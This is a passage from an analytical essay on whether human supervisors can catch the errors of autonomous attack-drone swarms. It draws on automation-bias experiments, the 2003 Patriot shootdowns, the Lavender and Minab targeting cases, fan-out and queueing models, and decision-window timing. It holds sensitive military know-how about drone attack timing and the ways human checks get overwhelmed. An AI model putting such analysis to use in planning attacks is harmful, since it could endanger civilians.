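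Each participant did five practice rounds with feedback and then ten real ones, with 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether the adviser was said to have completed extensive testing and training or to be still undergoing it.

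In Horowitz and Kahn's study, participants changed their answer 23 percent of the time. After AI advice, the chance of a change was 20 percent for those who knew least about AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate background in it and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people with a little knowledge of AI are overconfident in it and learn its limits as they find out more. Participants were also more likely to follow an adviser they believed was well tested, and those who had done well when practising the task changed their answers less.

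These differences are fairly small, and changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, since good advice can lead a person to correct an error. The results therefore show what makes people defer to a machine, but not how often people catch its errors. The participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than chance, so many of them had little reason to trust their own judgement over anyone's advice.

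In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the AI's advice, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of all trials with AI advice, compared with 9.0 percent for the survey group. Among the trials in these rounds where the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 percent after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

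A figure of 92 percent would overstate the share of the AI's errors that the cadets caught. The number of trials in the analysis suggests that it includes cases in which participants had already made the same mistake as the AI, so they had nothing to switch and the wrong answer stood. The practice scores allow a rough correction. Cadets got 77 percent of the practice aircraft right and the public got 52 percent. If they did equally well in the real rounds, the cadets stopped about 69 percent of the AI's wrong recommendations (77 − 8) and the public about 34 percent (52 − 18). Both estimates are probably too high because the real rounds were harder. Still, the cadets would clear the 50 percent break-even point in the earlier example, and the public would fall well short.

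The experiment is less informative about false refusals. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. But the advice was correct in only about half the trials, so the cadets would have had to reject more than 80 percent of it. Many of them probably already had the right answer and kept it.

The cadets' results offer some support for the compensation claim, but the study can't show that military training caused them, because the cadets volunteered, took the survey three years after the public did and already knew more about AI. A swarm supervisor would also have a harder job than the participants, who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's. A supervisor usually sees the machine's proposal first, and may have been watching a screen for six hours, which no participant had.

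### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, killing three aircrew. The ground-based system tracks objects in the air and classifies them by how they fly. Its operator is in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22–23 March. As it descended, the Patriot software classified it as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars) flying straight at the battery. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed both men on board the Tornado.

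The British inquiry's summary, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), shows that the battery crew had little information to check the software against. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were much too broad for the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power without warning the aircrew. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery crew couldn't see the wider air picture, which would probably have helped them recognise the aircraft. They had also been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, but waiting could have killed them if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile.

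After this, commanders added a human check. They kept the launchers on standby, so the system could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until someone brought a launcher to ready. On 2 April, interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. According to Hawley, the officer directing the batteries ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. The officer either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The missile hit a U.S. Navy F-18.

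The second shootdown is more worrying for anyone designing a human check, because the army had installed a safeguard to prevent a repeat of the first accident and its operator removed it by mistake.

The two shootdowns made up 18 percent of the Patriot's 11 engagements, a share that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. Yet the software may have misclassified only a tiny fraction of the aircraft it tracked. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine enemy missiles that threatened areas the Patriots were defending. If the software had misclassified one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would have proposed about four false targets along with the nine real ones, and about 31 percent of its proposals would have been wrong.

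The error rate e in the filter formula therefore depends on where an army uses the machine as well as on the quality of the software. A swarm that works well against a column of tanks in open country could make far more wrong proposals in a town with hundreds of civilian vehicles for every military one. Its supervisor would have more errors to catch, and they would probably be harder to spot.

Hawley thinks the army made the classic mistakes of trusting the automation too much and cutting its crews' training and experience after the Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991. He had warned about these dangers in a 1992 paper. He considers an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew to be fully automated in practice. According to an army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly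 for ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills they needed to track aircraft.

Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) puts more weight on how armed forces buy and develop software. Ding's explanation fits the Tornado case well, since better training would not have narrowed the software's criteria or delivered the missing radios. It is also compatible with Hawley's, because developers decide what an operator can see and change, while training determines what the operator does with it.

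After a Patriot shot down an F-18, the Air Force forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. There often wouldn't have been time to get permission against fast ballistic missiles, but fortunately no more Iraqi missiles came. The rule raised the filter's catch rate to nearly 100 percent, but also its false refusal rate.

### Lavender and the 20-second review

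The dispute over Israel's Lavender system concerns how much people checked its targets before attacks in Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported, based on interviews with Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, and the magazine said the check often consisted mainly of confirming that the target was a man. According to the report, the army knew that the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

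The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

Citing a later Washington Post investigation, Kahn and colleagues also say that the claim that operators had only seconds to decide is probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders were willing to accept under their rules of engagement. They accept that Israel used the system to generate targeting recommendations.

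Outsiders can't tell which account is right without records of how long reviewers took, what they looked at and how often they refused. The answer matters because the accounts call for different remedies. If reviewers checked little more than the target's sex, they would have caught the software's mistake when it picked a woman but not when it picked a man with the same name as a militant. Better information and more time could have helped them catch more errors. But if commanders knowingly accepted a high risk of error, a careful reviewer might have recognised the risk and still had no authority to refuse the target.

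A swarm supervisor could have time only for a quick look at a label, or the rules could require them to approve anything the software rates above 60 percent.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, and other counts are somewhat higher. The school, which had its own website, stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside the compound. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016.

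The American military was using Palantir's Maven Smart System to help plan its attacks. Maven combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence, and helps staff classify and rank targets. Military Times reports that Maven used Anthropic's Claude model to rank them. Admiral Brad Cooper, the U.S. commander in the region, said that AI systems helped staff process information but people made the final decisions.

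What went wrong at Minab is less certain, because the Pentagon hasn't published its investigation. The fullest account comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* summarises their description of the error:

1. The main targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guards facility.
2. An analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system with no connection to that database.
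3. The old classification therefore remained in place when staff prepared the strike.

The officials also said that the order for an overwhelming opening attack had left less time to check targets, and that the military had cut staff who worked on protecting civilians. Some staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir replied that it wasn't responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

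AI's role in choosing the school is still disputed. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Former military officials told the news site Semafor that people were to blame for feeding Maven outdated data. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but this was not a finding of the investigation. No published evidence shows that an AI system decided on its own to attack the school.

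A supervisor who looked only at Maven, or checked it against the same database, could hardly have caught the reported error. The analyst's note, recent satellite images and the school's website could all have revealed it. According to the officials, staff also expected the software to find problems in the data, even though it depended on people to keep that data up to date.

A swarm attacking fixed coordinates could repeat this failure. A supervisor with live video might have done better, since the school's playground and sports markings were visible from above. But video helps only if the supervisor uses it to check whether the target is right. A supervisor who already believes the building is a barracks may use it only to check that the drones have arrived.

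### Errors that leave no record

Defenders of human supervision can fairly object that the Patriot and Minab cases are known because they went wrong. When a supervisor refuses a proposed attack on a school bus, the only record may be a line in a classified log. Even if supervisors caught 95 of every 100 wrong proposals, investigations would focus on the five they missed.

Bode and Watts quote a reporter who accompanied Patriot batteries in 2003 and described operators seeing false missile tracks and wondering whether they were real. The batteries carried out only 11 engagements in the whole campaign, so crews probably let some false tracks pass without firing, though nobody has published how many.

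This is a strong objection to estimating the catch rate from accidents, but it isn't evidence that the rate is high, because the same missing records could also hide many careless approvals that happened to be correct. Accidents are still useful for finding which conditions failed, such as the missing air picture in Kuwait or the unconnected database before Minab.

An army could measure the catch rate by inserting known errors into realistic exercises and counting how many the supervisors stop. If they stopped 70 out of 100, the true rate would probably lie between about 60 and 78 percent, which is precise enough to tell whether the supervisors' catch rate is above a 50 percent break-even point. The exercises would have to include long quiet periods and plenty of correct proposals. Otherwise, supervisors would expect the errors, and the measured rate would be much too high.

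The formula still leaves out mistakes that people add themselves. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after the crew mistook the plane for a fighter. Kahn and colleagues say that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification. Bode and Watts say that Aegis couldn't determine aircraft types and that the crew misread some of what it showed. In both accounts, people introduced the mistake. The Navy responded with a seven-year research project and redesigned the displays to remove obvious sources of error.

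Simpler display features can also help a supervisor. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the machine's output and verify it independently. A swarm's control screen could show an unlabelled picture and reveal the software's answer only after the supervisor has said what the picture contains. The aircraft experiments followed the same order. This extra step takes time, but explanations aren't always a good substitute, because those that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

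After Minab, U.S. Central Command tightened its procedures and expanded the use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026). Palantir also built tools to look for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. These tools could catch many outdated entries if they draw on sources that the original database lacked. But staff had reportedly expected Maven to do this kind of checking already, so another automatic check might make them even less careful.

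Training has a mixed record. After 2003, the army taught Patriot operators how to question the system's classifications and added incidents like the two shootdowns to their training. Hawley thinks perhaps the most important change was that the army accepted that the system can be wrong. But by 2017 the army had not substantially lengthened the training, and similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when operators faced situations they hadn't practised.

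He points to air traffic control centres, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier decks as places where people stay reliable in complex, unpredictable conditions. People there watch constantly for small errors, which takes experience and an organisation willing to support them. Patriot units didn't meet that standard, partly because the army moved operators to other jobs before they had become truly proficient.

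## How many machines one person can supervise

A supervisor who catches most of one drone's mistakes may catch a much smaller share when fifty drones need attention. The number of machines one person can supervise effectively at once is called fan-out. Published figures range from less than one to about a hundred, mainly because participants' jobs differed widely between studies. Some steered each robot and others gave orders to a whole group, but hardly any had to decide whether a target was the right one.

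### The fan-out formula

The early work on fan-out came from Brigham Young University in Utah. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can work while its user ignores it. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), then proposed a formula:

fan-out = activity time ÷ interaction time

Activity time is how long a robot keeps making progress after a command, and interaction time is how long a person must attend to it for each command. If a robot works for a minute after each command and needs ten seconds of attention, one person can supervise six of them, which is a fan-out of six. A car needs steering for almost as long as it moves, so one person can drive only one at a time.

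Olsen and Wood used activity time because neglect time gave results that were too high. They had measured neglect time by putting simulated robots in random places and timing how long each could run before it got stuck. But real users often redirected a robot before it reached an obstacle, or gave it only short trips because they didn't trust it with long ones. Fan-out therefore depends on how much people trust a machine as well as on what it can do. An operator who has just seen a drone mistake a tractor for a tank will probably check on it more often.

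To test the formula, Olsen and Wood had groups of eight people race for prize money. Each person used 18 simulated robots to find ten targets in a maze. The simplest robots drove straight ahead until they hit something, while the smartest planned a route around nearby obstacles. In a crowded maze, people kept an average of 1.5 simple robots or 5.1 smart ones moving, and in a more open maze they kept 9.1 smart ones moving. When Olsen and Wood made the simple robots faster, fan-out fell to 0.9, so people couldn't keep even one robot busy on average, which is a concern for drones because they move fast.

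The experiments also showed that interaction time varies. With more robots, people seemed to spend extra time choosing which one to help and remembering what it was doing, so a fan-out calculated from a test with one or two robots will probably be too high for a large group.

Researchers often mention a limit of about eight robots, which is plausible for the smarter robots in Olsen and Wood's study but isn't a general limit on human attention. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (Becker, Ertel and McLurkin, 2014) credits Olsen and Wood with finding a plateau at eight, after which extra robots helped less and less. Olsen and Wood's paper has a diagram of what a plateau would look like and gives 4 to 12 robots as an example of a range to test, but it doesn't report a plateau at eight. They thought finding the plateau would take too many trials, so they counted active robots instead.

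Becker and colleagues say that they found tasks with no plateau in their own work. They built an online game in which players steered up to 500 simulated robots, and recorded more than 11,000 sessions. In one task, players pushed a large object through a maze and finished fastest with about 130 robots, which is still a limit of a kind but far above eight. Every robot obeyed the same command, so steering 130 took no more commands than steering one.

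### Fifty drones and one queue

Machines need help at irregular times, and some have to wait, but the fan-out formula assumes that a person can move smoothly from one machine to the next. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (Hussein and Abbass, 2018) describes a model by Donmez and colleagues that treats the operator like a single clerk serving a queue.

Suppose fifty drones each need a decision every ten minutes on average, so the operator gets five requests a minute. Suppose also that each decision takes 20 seconds, about what one Israeli officer described spending on each Lavender target. The operator can then answer only three requests a minute, so the backlog grows by two a minute and reaches 60 after half an hour.

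If five requests arrive per minute, an operator who needs 10 seconds for each can answer six per minute and keeps up. But the average request still waits a minute for its answer, because requests sometimes arrive close together and the operator has little spare time to catch up. At 5 seconds per decision, the average falls to about nine seconds. In the simplest model with random arrivals, the average time from request to answer is 1 ÷ (μ − λ), where μ is the number of requests the operator can answer per minute and λ is the number that arrive. This gives 1 ÷ (6 − 5) = 1 minute in the first case and 1 ÷ (12 − 5) = 1/7 of a minute in the second.

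The table shows what happens when an operator who needs 10 seconds per decision gets more drones.

| Drones | Share of time the operator is busy | Average time to an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 20 seconds |
| 40 | 67% | 30 seconds |
| 50 | 83% | 1 minute |
| 55 | 92% | 2 minutes |
| 58 | 97% | 5 minutes |
| 60 | 100% | Grows without limit |

The fan-out formula would put the limit at 60 drones, since ten minutes divided by ten seconds is 60. With 60 drones, however, the operator can never catch up after a busy spell. An army that wants answers within half a minute on average would have to limit itself to 40 drones per operator.

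The model makes several assumptions:

- Requests arrive at random and independently of one another.
- Decision times vary a lot, with many short ones and a few long ones.
- One operator answers requests in order and never gets tired.
- Drones keep sending new requests at the same rate even if nobody has answered the old ones.

Some of these assumptions make the model too pessimistic. If every decision took exactly 10 seconds, the average time to an answer with fifty drones would be 35 seconds instead of a minute. If each drone waited for its answer before asking again, the backlog at 20 seconds per decision would level off, with about 20 drones waiting nearly seven minutes each. Others make it too optimistic. Hussein and Abbass cite research showing that interruptions and frequent switching between tasks slow people down and cause more errors, so decisions may take longer as the queue grows.

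The assumption that requests are independent is the least realistic one for an attack. Drones that take off together tend to arrive together, and many may propose targets at once when a column of vehicles comes into view. If all fifty drones send requests at the same moment, once every ten minutes, the operator still gets an average of five requests a minute. But at 10 seconds per request, the last drone waits 8 minutes and 20 seconds for its answer, and the average wait is 4 minutes and 15 seconds. At 5 seconds per request, the average wait is just over two minutes, about 15 times as long as with random arrivals. A commander could spread out the requests by sending the drones in small groups, but would lose much of the advantage of attacking with many at once.

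When the operator can't keep up, the consequences depend on what the drones do if they get no answer. In the earlier example, the drones propose 1,000 attacks, 100 of them wrong, and the supervisor catches 70 percent of the errors. If five proposals arrive each minute and each takes 20 seconds to check, the supervisor can check only 600 of the 1,000.

| Supervisor | Wrong attacks | Correct attacks carried out |
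|---|---|---|
| Checks all 1,000 | 30 | 855 |
| On the loop, checks 600 and the rest go ahead | 58 | 873 |
| In the loop, checks 600 and the rest expire | 18 | 513 |

On the loop, the catch rate across all proposals falls to 42 percent, although the supervisor checks each one as carefully as before. At that rate, the supervised machine still carries out more wrong attacks than an unsupervised machine that makes half as many errors. In the loop, the overload prevents wrong attacks but also prevents 342 correct ones. A commander who sees this will probably tell the supervisor to decide faster.

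The commander could also add a second supervisor. In the same random-arrival model, two people who share the queue and each take 20 seconds per decision would answer the average request in about 65 seconds. This works, but it reduces the staff savings that the swarm was meant to provide.

### Orders to the group

When an operator commands machines as a group, adding more machines can add little to the operator's workload. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues, 2018) expresses the time an operator needs as f(N) × interaction time, where N is the number of machines. If the operator handles each machine separately, f(N) can equal N, so twice as many machines take twice as long. With a group order, such as "search these four streets", software decides which machines go where. The order takes about as long to give to 80 drones as to eight,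 so f(N) stays nearly constant.

A display that summarizes the swarm helps the supervisor steer it but hides the individual machines. In another of Becker and colleagues' experiments, players finished faster when the screen showed only the swarm's average position and spread than when it showed every robot. Test players found it overwhelming to track 100 robots. But if the map shows the swarm only as an oval, the supervisor won't see that one drone has left the group and is heading for a school.

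Group orders also don't reduce the number of targets that need checking. One order may send 100 drones into a town, but if they find 30 possible targets and the supervisor spends 20 seconds on each, the checks take ten minutes. The supervisor could approve all 30 together, but that would be like approving a column of trucks without looking at each one. A system can therefore have a fan-out of 100 for movement and a much lower one for checking attacks.

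### Neglect benevolence

An operator can also give a swarm too much attention. In an effect called neglect benevolence, a swarm sometimes does better if its operator waits before giving another order, because stepping in too early can disrupt it while it is still settling.

Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, tested this with 21 people who each guided 40 simulated robots around an open area to find 40 targets. The swarm needed time to carry out a change of direction:

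1. The operator orders the swarm to go east.
2. Each robot misreads the direction by a random amount, so some head north-east and others south-east.
3. Every two seconds, each robot adjusts its course to the average of its own and its neighbours'. After several rounds, robots that can sense one another, directly or through others, move the same way.
4. If the operator sends a new direction too soon, every robot misreads that one too, and the averaging starts again with the robots more spread out.

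In one version of the test, orders took ten seconds to reach the robots and the picture took ten seconds to come back. The delay made people more patient. They gave an average of 17.8 orders, compared with 27.8 without the delay, and the swarm held together better.

Waiting kept the swarm together, but people still found fewer targets with the delay, an average of 16.7 instead of 19.9. When the screen predicted where the robots would be after the delay, people found 18.9 targets, which was not significantly different from the result without a delay.

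Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, proved that the effect exists for a class of mathematical models of swarms and gave a way to calculate the best moment to give an order. They point out that people have a limited ability to judge that moment. But Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, found that people can learn to get close to the best timing, and that displays showing how far the swarm has settled can help.

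Attack drones could have a similar problem. While they are dividing up targets, two of them may briefly head for the same truck. If an operator corrects this by hand, the drones may start reassigning targets again, although they would have resolved the conflict themselves a few seconds later.

The experiments were about steering, so they give no reason to wait before stopping an attack on a bus. Engineers could design a "hold fire" order that blocks attacks without changing where the drones fly. But the supervisor would still have to tell a swarm that is settling from one that is going wrong, and the two could look much the same on a display that shows only the group.

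### OFFSET and the swarm of 100 robots

The strongest evidence that one person can command a large swarm comes from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a program of the US military research agency DARPA. It held six field exercises in mock towns used for army training. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied the last exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Their team's swarm was made up of small ground vehicles and quadcopters. On the main days of the study, it had between 81 and 93 real robots and at least 30 simulated ones.

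The commander wore a virtual reality headset that showed a model of the town. The team had prepared a plan, which the commander launched in stages. The commander also added orders, such as to survey a building. Software usually chose which robots would go, and the robots found their own routes. In an account from Oregon State University, Adams compared the commander to a quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments.

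Two swarm commanders wore sensors that recorded signs such as heart rate, breathing and speech, and a program used these to estimate their workload every five seconds. Across 12 shifts, about 3 percent of the estimates (377 of 12,181) were above the threshold for overload. Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can supervise such a swarm.

That conclusion seems right for giving orders, although the test conditions were favourable. Both commanders had helped develop the system and had been on the project since 2017. Rain moved four of the shifts to a hotel conference room, where the whole swarm was simulated. The commander also had help from other people, who changed batteries, watched for danger and sometimes told the commander what to do next. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues had to estimate visual workload using an average from a model of a different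 task. That is a serious gap because the job consists largely of looking.

Overload was more frequent than the 3 percent average during busy periods. For 35 minutes on 16 November, the team tried to keep as many robots as possible moving while important visitors watched. During that time, 16 percent of the estimates showed overload, compared with about 5 percent during the rest of the shift. The longest unbroken overload came the next day and lasted more than four minutes, while the team struggled with a failing communications network.

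Commanding robots as a group kept the workload low only while the automation and the network worked, and an enemy would try to disrupt both. One commander felt "red lined" when the software couldn't be trusted to choose the robots. In one such case, the commander had to pick out simulated drones one by one, because launching a real one by mistake could have endangered people nearby. Another time, the commander said "we were flying blind" because the robots' reported positions were at least half a minute old.

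On the last day, the two commanders shared the swarm, and each took half of the team's area. One said this lowered the workload, but the other said it increased the workload because they had to keep telling each other what they were doing. The queue model leaves out this extra communication between supervisors.

OFFSET did not test judgement about targets. Printed markers, similar to QR codes, represented civilians, enemy fighters and explosives. A robot's camera read the marker and software looked up what it meant, so nobody had to judge from a blurred image whether a person was armed. Adams and colleagues say that real image recognition could make more errors and increase the commander's workload.

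They also expect even a few live video feeds to add to the workload. In earlier exercises, video wasn't very useful outdoors because the pictures were poor, bandwidth was limited and robots often lost contact. This is a problem for the compensation claim, because supervisors need clear pictures to catch many of the software's errors.

### Newer tests and the missing measurement

Swarms also change size during a mission, as drones crash or reinforcements arrive. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, April 2026) examines how this affects people. In the study, 34 online participants watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone disappeared partway through each clip. Participants then reported its colour and rated their mental workload from 1 to 7.

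After a small increase in the number of drones, people tended to report a workload equal to or lower than when the number stayed constant. After a small decrease, they tended to report an equal or higher workload, as if they still felt the effort of watching the larger group. These effects faded when the number changed by eight or more. Small changes had little effect on accuracy, but it fell after large increases and rose slightly after large decreases.

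If this holds for real operators, a supervisor who has just lost two drones out of 20 may not feel any relief, and one who suddenly gets 12 more may miss things. But the study was small, and its task was very simple. It measured how well people can watch a moving group, which software could often do for them. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that a real operator would spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems.

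British Army soldiers had completed eight weeks of experiments with a real swarm of eight drones by September 2026, according to Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory. Before the experiments, two industry teams, one led by Saab's BlueBear and the other by Applied Intuition, demonstrated competing systems. The army is interested in tasks such as surveillance and reconnaissance, and plans more trials through 2027.

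These trials use soldiers instead of developers, so they could be more informative than OFFSET about ordinary operators. But Dstl's announcement doesn't report how many people controlled the eight drones, how hard they had to work or how often they made mistakes. It describes tests of flying and tasking, and gives no results on operators' judgement about targets.

*Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) describes a laboratory study that comes closer to testing judgement. One person supervised four groups of 200 simulated drones. Each group searched for possible sites and tried to agree on the best one, as bees do when choosing a new hive, and the operator could influence the choice. Roundtree and colleagues report that in an earlier test of this kind of task, adding an operator to the better decision program raised accuracy on the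 hard choices by 25 percent. They also cite an experiment in which light human influence worked best when the information about the sites was reliable, and heavy influence when it was wrong or incomplete.

This gives the compensation claim some support, because it suggests that people can help a very large swarm most when its information is poor. But the operators were choosing the best of several sites, not judging whether a truck was military or civilian, and a bad choice would not have killed anyone.

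None of these studies measured how the share of errors a supervisor catches changes as the number of machines increases. The West Point cadets judged whether aircraft were friendly, but only one at a time, while the OFFSET commanders handled about a hundred robots without identifying any targets. An army could measure this by giving the same supervisors 5, 20 and then 100 drones in exercises with planted identification errors.

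### What an operator ratio leaves out

Armies and manufacturers advertise how many drones one operator can control. In March 2026, Chinese state television showed a system called Atlas, whose command vehicle reportedly lets one person manage up to 96 drones. SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* notes that nobody has independently verified this. In the demonstration, Atlas itself reportedly identified which of three similar targets was the command vehicle. Supervising 96 drones is much easier for one person who doesn't have to identify the target.

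The Pentagon, too, announced software in November 2026 that lets one operator control a mixed group of uncrewed machines, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Pentagon Announces Development of Software to Control Drone Swarms* (2026).

Ratios in actual use are much lower. Swarmer's usual team has three people for three drones, and only one of them is the operator, so it saves far less labour than the one-to-three ratio suggests. The Straits Times reports that the company says it has tested swarms of up to 25 drones.

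In civilian policing, the American aviation regulator has allowed one pilot in Las Vegas to oversee up to four drones since September 2025. It approved 12 more public safety agencies for multi-drone flights in 2026, according to *The BVLOS revolution continues*, sponsored content from Skydio, which makes the Las Vegas drones. A police pilot may have to watch an emergency through one drone while software flies another home. The operator of Atlas oversees 24 times as many drones but has a different job, so the ratio doesn't measure how capable the two are.

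A more useful figure than the number of drones would be the number of target decisions a supervisor can make per hour while catching a known share of errors. A supervisor who needs 20 seconds per proposed target and keeps half of each hour free for sudden bursts can review 90 proposals an hour, whether they come from ten drones or a thousand.

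## Whether a human decision can arrive in time

A supervisor who can review 90 proposals an hour may still answer many of them too late. The decision window is the time between a machine's request for a decision and the last moment when that decision can change the outcome. For an attack drone, the window usually ends slightly before impact, because a diving drone needs time to turn away.

Suppose a drone's software notices a truck 1,000 metres ahead, and the drone closes at 40 metres a second. It will hit the truck in 25 seconds. With plausible guesses for each stage, the time might go like this:

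| Stage | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Software recognises the truck and sends a request | 2 |
| The picture reaches the operator | 1 |
| The request waits while the operator finishes another one | 5 |
| The operator judges the picture | 10 |
| The answer reaches the drone | 1 |
| The drone turns away, if the answer is no | 2 |
| Time to spare | 4 |

The window lasts 21 seconds, from the drone's request until two seconds before impact. If the operator needed 20 seconds to judge the picture instead of 10, the answer would arrive four seconds after the explosion. Supervising more drones also makes late answers more common. In the random-arrivals model, with decisions that take 10 seconds on average, an operator with 30 drones would answer about 61 percent of requests in time, and an operator with 50 would answer 27 percent in time.

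If approval comes too late, the army misses an attack, though the drone may be able to circle back and try again, whereas a veto that comes too late can't stop the attack.

Engineers can give the operator more time by having drones report objects from farther away. Reporting at 2,000 metres would add 25 seconds, but the truck would look half as wide and cover a quarter as many pixels. The operator would therefore see less detail unless the army paid for a better camera.

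### Parked trucks, moving soldiers and incoming drones

An operator has the most time to decide when the target is a parked truck. The drone can orbit while the operator looks, as Pasika's drones do, until its battery runs low or someone shoots it down. An army that attacks parked vehicles without a person's approval usually can't cite a lack of time as the reason, although it may have too few operators or no working radio link.

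The operator has much less time when the soldiers are moving. If they are 100 metres from a trench and run at 3 metres a second, they reach cover in about 33 seconds. A drone 1,000 metres away needs 25 of those seconds to reach them. If it waits for approval before setting off, the request, the judgement and the reply must fit into eight seconds. If it flies towards the soldiers while the operator decides, and attacks only after approval, the operator has more than 20 seconds and a picture that improves as the drone gets closer.

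Defence against an incoming swarm is the hardest case. Suppose radar detects 30 attack drones 3 kilometres from a base, flying at 50 metres a second, and the defenders want to stop them at least 500 metres away. The attackers reach that line in 50 seconds. Interceptor drones that fly at 80 metres a second need about six seconds to reach it, so the last one must leave within 44 seconds of detection. A supervisor who spends 20 seconds on each attacker would have time to review only two of the 30.

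However, the supervisor could still make one decision about the whole group, such as confirming that no friendly or civilian aircraft are in that part of the sky. Lockheed Martin's *T-REX Demo* describes a defensive swarm with a similar division of work. Software places the defending drones in the attackers' path and reshapes the barrier when the attackers split up or accelerate. The operator decides when interceptions may begin by switching the drones to terminal guidance. The drones then lock onto individual attackers, and onboard software steers the last stretch to the target, which is too fast for a person to control.

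### Five drones and one tank

A 2026 demonstration by Auterion shows how little time can remain after a person's decision. RTVI's *Bloomberg*, a Russian-language summary of a Bloomberg report, describes the test on a farm in Maryland. Five small quadcopters took off and formed a V. The operator pointed out a tank about 200 metres away and assigned each drone a different part of it. The drones then flew to the tank autonomously and hit its side one after another, carrying chalk instead of explosives.

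The operator was in the loop because they decided that the object was a tank, that it was a legitimate target, and that it was worth five drones. The software tracked the marked spots and corrected each drone's path.

The situation could still change after the order. RTVI gives no speed, but at 20 metres a second the flight would take ten seconds. In that time, the tank's crew could climb out with their hands up, or a civilian car could pull in behind it. Smoke could hide the tank, and the software could lose its marked spot and pick up a similar shape nearby. The first hit could destroy the tank, making the other four drones unnecessary. An operator with live video and an abort command could respond to some of these changes, especially because the drones arrived one at a time, but RTVI's account doesn't mention an abort command.

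Ten seconds is a fairly short gap, but the risk grows with distance. If the operator gave the same order from 5 kilometres away, the flight would take more than four minutes at that speed, enough time for a bus to arrive and unload. The time between a person's last look at the target and the impact is therefore a better measure of control than whether a person approved the attack.

Auterion sells this independence as an advantage. *How Auterion's Nemyx Accelerated Swarming in Days at JPMRC* (Kirkendall, 2025) describes an American army exercise in Hawaii in which an operator marked four light vehicles on a screen and a swarm then made a simulated attack on them with no further input. Soldiers with no piloting experience learned to fly these coordinated attacks in under two hours. They can probably learn how to mark a vehicle in that time, but they can't learn much about which vehicles to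 leave alone. The largest swarm in the exercise had 20 drones, and Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, told Janes that the software could support hundreds (Rozouvan, 2026, *Auterion's Nemyx software capable of supporting hundreds of UAVs in swarm*).

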